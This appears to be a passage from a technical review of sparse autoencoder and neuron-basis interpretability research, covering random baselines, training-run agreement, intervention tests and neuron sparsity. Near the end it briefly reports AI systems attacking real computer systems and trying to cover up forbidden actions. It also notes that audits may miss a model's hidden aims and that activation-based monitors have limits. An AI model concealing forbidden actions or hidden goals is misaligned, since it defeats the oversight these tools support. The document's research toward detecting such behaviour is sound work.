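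Claims that latents are readable, that they are useful, and that they are units of the model need different evidence. Latents are readable if their descriptions predict their activity on new text better than descriptions of meaningless latents predict theirs. They are useful if they do a job better than simpler methods do. The claim that they are units needs the most evidence. Changing a latent while the model runs should affect how the model handles what the latent stands for and little else, and other ways of dividing up the same activation should predict the model's behavior less well.

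### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, who showed on artificial data that an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most features, also ran a control on real activations. They trained SAEs in which one part stayed random, and compared them with fully trained ones:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder trains as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
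- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training sets only its threshold and the direction it adds.

The activations came from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and each was trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

Korznikov and colleagues scored the SAEs on reconstruction and on three tests that researchers often treat as evidence of real features. For interpretability, they ran a detection test on 200 latents, in which GPT-4o-mini both wrote the descriptions and applied them. For probing, they tested whether a classifier could detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from the single most relevant latent. For editing, they used the RAVEL test, which copies some latent values from one token to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should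 make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The RAVEL score is the average of how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves other facts alone.

The best random baselines came very close to the trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72. These figures come from different baselines, however. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, the results were:

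| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across all the layers and SAE types tested this way, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

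### Why the metrics are the main problem

A test is evidence for real features only if real features pass it more often than meaningless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of real features and 87% of meaningless latents pass an interpretability test. If a latent had even odds of being real before the test, passing would raise the probability only to 51%. The latent may still be real, so Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

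The baselines are also only partly random. In both decoder baselines, the encoder still learns when each latent should be active. The interpretability and probing tests depend only on when latents are active, so they measure something learned even when the directions are fixed. The directions of the frozen decoder in the table also came from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they already contained some information about the model.

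A soft-frozen direction can still turn substantially toward a feature. It must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees and gain a component of 0.6 in a new direction at right angles to the old one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Turning toward the feature can raise this to about 0.6, roughly the similarity that the clear "starts with S" latent had with its probe in the first-letter experiments. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, which rules out an exact match but not a similarity of 0.6.

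Their own results suggest that small changes in direction matter. The BatchTopK SAE explained 43% of the variance and scored 0.56 on editing when its directions were fixed at uniformly random values. It explained 69% and scored 0.68 when the directions could turn by up to 18 degrees. The probing score did not rise, which is a reason to distrust the probing test.

The frozen encoder is the strictest control for interpretability, because training cannot change what its latents respond to. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so learned activation patterns seem to matter for that measure. Its probing score of 0.64 was still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

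Another weakness of the editing test is that an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 on average, with 0 for making the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone. On layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, whether or not it had random parts. This is probably because the edits hardly worked, not because random SAEs are as good as trained ones. On layer 12, the gap between the frozen decoder's 0.55 and the trained SAE's 0.72 is also larger than it first appears, since they are about 0.05 and 0.22 above the score for changing nothing.

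### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. As Korznikov and colleagues note, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs produce features even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text.

An SAE can learn interpretable latents even from a transformer with random weights, because the text still has structure. The transformer gives each token its own starting vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. The activation at "raining" therefore differs from the activation at "dogs", and an SAE can learn a latent that is active only on "raining". A person could easily describe that latent, although the model doesn't use the concept of rain.

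Readable latents can therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. This problem is probably worst for latents that respond to single words. A latent that is active on "dogs" only when "cats and dogs" means heavy rain would be harder to attribute to the text alone, because it depends on a particular combination of words. A fair comparison would count how many single-word and context-dependent latents appear in a trained model but not in a copy with random weights.

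### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE discovers the model's own units, retraining it from different random weights should produce the same ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, citing work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose. Researchers can prevent some of this disagreement. In models with massive activations, for example, Delisle and Tan made the latents that looked most important far more consistent between runs by handling the dominant component separately.

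Peng and colleagues prove that the right dictionary is unique under three assumptions: every activation is an exact sum of at most K features, all combinations of K features occur in enough variety, and the feature directions are distinct enough to tell such sums apart. No other dictionary of the same size can then reproduce every activation with at most K active latents, so two training runs that both achieve this at that size must have found the same dictionary. A smaller dictionary can reproduce every activation only by using at least 2K latents on some inputs.

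Real SAEs are not perfect, so the theorem leaves open several explanations for the disagreement. Its assumptions may be false, training may get stuck in poor solutions, or two SAEs may each have room for only some of the many real features and learn different subsets. Training a much larger SAE would help to test the last explanation, because if it is right, the larger SAE should contain latents from both runs.

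Two runs can also learn the same feature with different directions. Take the general feature "starts with S", with direction a, and the specific feature "short", with direction b. On "short", the activation is a + b. Another SAE could represent it as

2.5a + (b − 1.5a),

which gives the same result. Both SAEs have one latent that is active on all words starting with S and another that is active only on "short". But the two directions for "short" have a cosine similarity of only 0.55, so a comparison that requires 0.7 would count them as different. It is therefore better to compare when latents are active as well as where they point.

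### Agreement across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle by matching latents by direction, and they also matched them by when they were active. Matching by activity gave somewhat less agreement between SAEs of different sizes. For one embedding model, 60% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAE persisted in all the larger ones, and for the other, 66% did. Across different training datasets, the share was 22% to 61%, about the same as when matching by direction.

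Peng and colleagues also grouped the same data with k-means, which assigns each text to one of a fixed number of clusters, and got a different result. As they added clusters, the clusters became smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added narrower ones. Together with the low agreement for PCA directions, this is good evidence that the recurring latents are more than accidents of one training run.

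The recurring latents could still reflect structure in the texts rather than in the embedding models. Repeating the comparison on an embedding model with random weights would help separate the two.

Latents that do not recur may be mixtures of separate meanings. One latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* franchise. The SAE with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these meanings. A researcher with only the smaller SAE might have concluded that the model groups these meanings together, although the grouping came from the SAE's small dictionary.

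### Tests with a partly known answer

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, but researchers may know some of them for a narrow task. They can do this with board games because the rules determine the position after every move. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues compared SAE latents from a board-game model with properties of the board, such as whether a knight stands on a particular square. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) points out a difficulty with this kind of test. The model may not compute with a property that makes sense to a player, so a missing latent is not necessarily a failure of the SAE.

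One test uses a language task that earlier work had analyzed in detail. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small solves this by detecting the repeated name and its position, then copying the other name. The properties that matter are therefore the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary from these properties in four steps:

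1. Compute the average activation at one of the model's components over all sentences.
2. Compute the average over only those sentences where the correct answer is "Mary".
3. Subtract the first average from the second. If they are (2, 1) and (5, 1), the vector for "the answer is Mary" is (3, 0).
4. Repeat this for every name and for both orders. The reconstruction of any activation is the overall average plus the three vectors that apply to the sentence.

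They tested whether the reconstructions are sufficient by putting them into the model and measuring how much of its preference for the correct name remained. This preference, measured as a difference in log-probability, is normally about 3.3, so a preference of 2.64 with the reconstructions would give a score of 2.64/3.3 = 0.8. They tested whether the reconstructions are necessary by keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error, and checking whether the preference disappeared. They also edited single properties, for example by replacing the vector for "Mary" with the one for "Mike". The reference dictionary did well on all of these tests, so they could use it as a standard for SAEs.

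SAEs trained on web text and those trained on the task's own sentences both had interpretable latents for the task. Some of the task-specific SAEs could edit the properties about as well as the reference dictionary, and gated and TopK SAEs were the most competitive. Editing is a more demanding test than finding a readable description, because the latents had to change the model's answer in the intended way.

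The evidence from Makelov and colleagues better supports the claim that SAE latents are useful than the claim that they are the model's own units. They designed their tests so that an SAE could pass with different latents from the reference dictionary, provided they worked equally well. The SAEs also tended to split one concept into many latents and to favor strong features. The best editing results required training the SAEs on the task itself, which researchers can do only when they already know which task they want to study.

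### Evidence from interventions

A latent can affect the output without being a single unit in the model's computation. In the earlier "heavy rain" example, one later component might read only "rain" and another only "large amount". Removing the latent would change what both components do, even though the model uses the two properties separately. Changing one property alone would test for this. If only one of the two components responds, the latent is a mixture of the two properties rather than a unit.

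The result of an intervention also depends on whether it strengthens latents or removes them. If four latents each carry part of a concept, strengthening one may be enough to change the model's answer, while removing one leaves the other three in place. For this reason, *SAEBench* includes tests that set latents to zero. In one, researchers train a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then zero the latents most relevant to one class. If the SAE separates the classes well, only the probe for that class should become less accurate.

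Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test and on several others that measure how well an SAE separates concepts, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. The removal tests show differences between SAE types that interpretability scores often do not. However, the removal tests rely on probes that researchers trained, which may respond to the activations differently from the model's own layers.

The circuit experiments of Marks and colleagues avoid that problem because removing a few latents disrupted the model's own choice of verb. This is some of the best evidence that latents can capture something the model uses, though another set of directions might still divide the same computation more naturally.

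### Discovery and auditing

Latents may be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labeled examples to produce a list of candidate features. Peng and colleagues used only the activity of latents to extract 114,762 pairs, each consisting of a broad feature and a narrower one. The pairs form chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

Several discoveries described earlier, such as the wrong labels in a grammar dataset, began with a latent. People could confirm these discoveries by looking at the data, whether or not the latent was a unit of the model's computation.

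An audit of a model's motives is harder to confirm this way. In the comparison on Claude Haiku 3.5, the SAE apparently had no latent for the shared cause of the model's odd habits. A model could therefore have a hidden aim even if an auditor finds no suspicious latent.

### The case for individual neurons

All of this assumes that researchers need a learned dictionary. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Several groups challenged that view in late 2026.

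A neuron here is one unit of a transformer's feed-forward layers. In most current models, it computes two numbers from the residual stream, passes one through an activation function that is close to zero for negative inputs, and multiplies the result by the other. It then scales a fixed vector by this product and adds it to the residual stream. The product can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add its vector or the opposite one. Researchers call these its two poles.

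Neurons have an advantage over SAE latents because the model already computes with them. Using neurons doesn't require training a second network to divide up the activation, so it avoids the differences between SAE training runs. The remaining question is whether people can understand neurons.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3 32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

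The essay attributes much of the apparent confusion to a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata also reexamined InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the source of some of the best-known examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

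Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is a rough estimate. It depends on how many weak activations you count and what you consider a single function. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages and steam engines. People can easily find a connection between two inputs after seeing both, so a better test is whether a description of the neuron predicts which new inputs will activate it.

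### Predicting what neurons do

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

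They also removed neurons and replaced their strong activations with values that a language model had predicted from the neurons' descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. This is stronger evidence than the 95%, because predicting how strongly a unit activates is harder than predicting whether it is active. Random text is an easy contrast, so an overly broad description can do well against it.

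Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's roles by its connections to other neurons, rather than by how similar its inputs looked. They found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several unrelated roles.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the name "John" more likely when the text refers to either the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron makes the same contribution for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

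Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, which estimates a direction's effect on the model's output by averaging it over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt this average, and propose a version that filters them out. The 1% figure may therefore change somewhat with better tools.

Neurons also seem useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

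### How many neurons one token needs

Understanding neurons one at a time helps less if each prediction depends on a huge number of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Marks and colleagues had earlier needed at least 100 times as many neurons as latents to explain subject-verb agreement. These counts depend on how researchers estimate each unit's effect, which may explain part of the difference.

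Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This procedure is a bottleneck, similar to a TopK code that uses the model's own neurons as the dictionary, and the rise in loss measures the effect of what it discards.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for the same 2.9% rise. The share of neurons fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose:

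| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas SAEs usually have tens to a few hundred active latents. The comparison is not entirely fair, because SAEs may raise the model's loss by more than 2.9%.

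The result for Qwen3.6 is also less impressive when one counts all its active neurons. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that, with that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, while ranking all neurons together would require keeping only 12%. This is consistent with the claim that single neurons have clear functions, but it suggests that a complete explanation of one prediction would be extremely long.

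Other researchers doubt the broader claims. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. The summary also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

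### What would remain for learned dictionaries

If most neurons are understandable, SAEs trained on feed-forward layers lose much of their purpose. Researchers could study the neurons directly, without reconstruction errors or latents that absorb each other's features. At the least, every SAE should have to outperform two controls, the neurons themselves and SAEs with random parts.

In the residual stream, by contrast, individual dimensions have no special role. The stream also contains information that attention brings in from other tokens, so neurons show what the feed-forward layers add but not everything a later layer receives. To find out what the whole activation at "dogs" contains, researchers would still need probes, an SAE or some other way to choose directions.

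Neurons and latents may also describe the same computation at different levels. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. In those cases, no single neuron represents the fact, even though each neuron involved is interpretable. A latent that represents the whole fact could be a convenient summary without being a unit of computation.

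### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how they work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that could help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

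Much of the reason is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less about what they are doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These reasons would apply even if SAE latents were exactly the model's own units.

But Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, while work on translating activations into text is progressing. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to help monitor deployed models. A monitor can be useful without a correct list of the model's units, because its developers can test it on known cases of bad behavior. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
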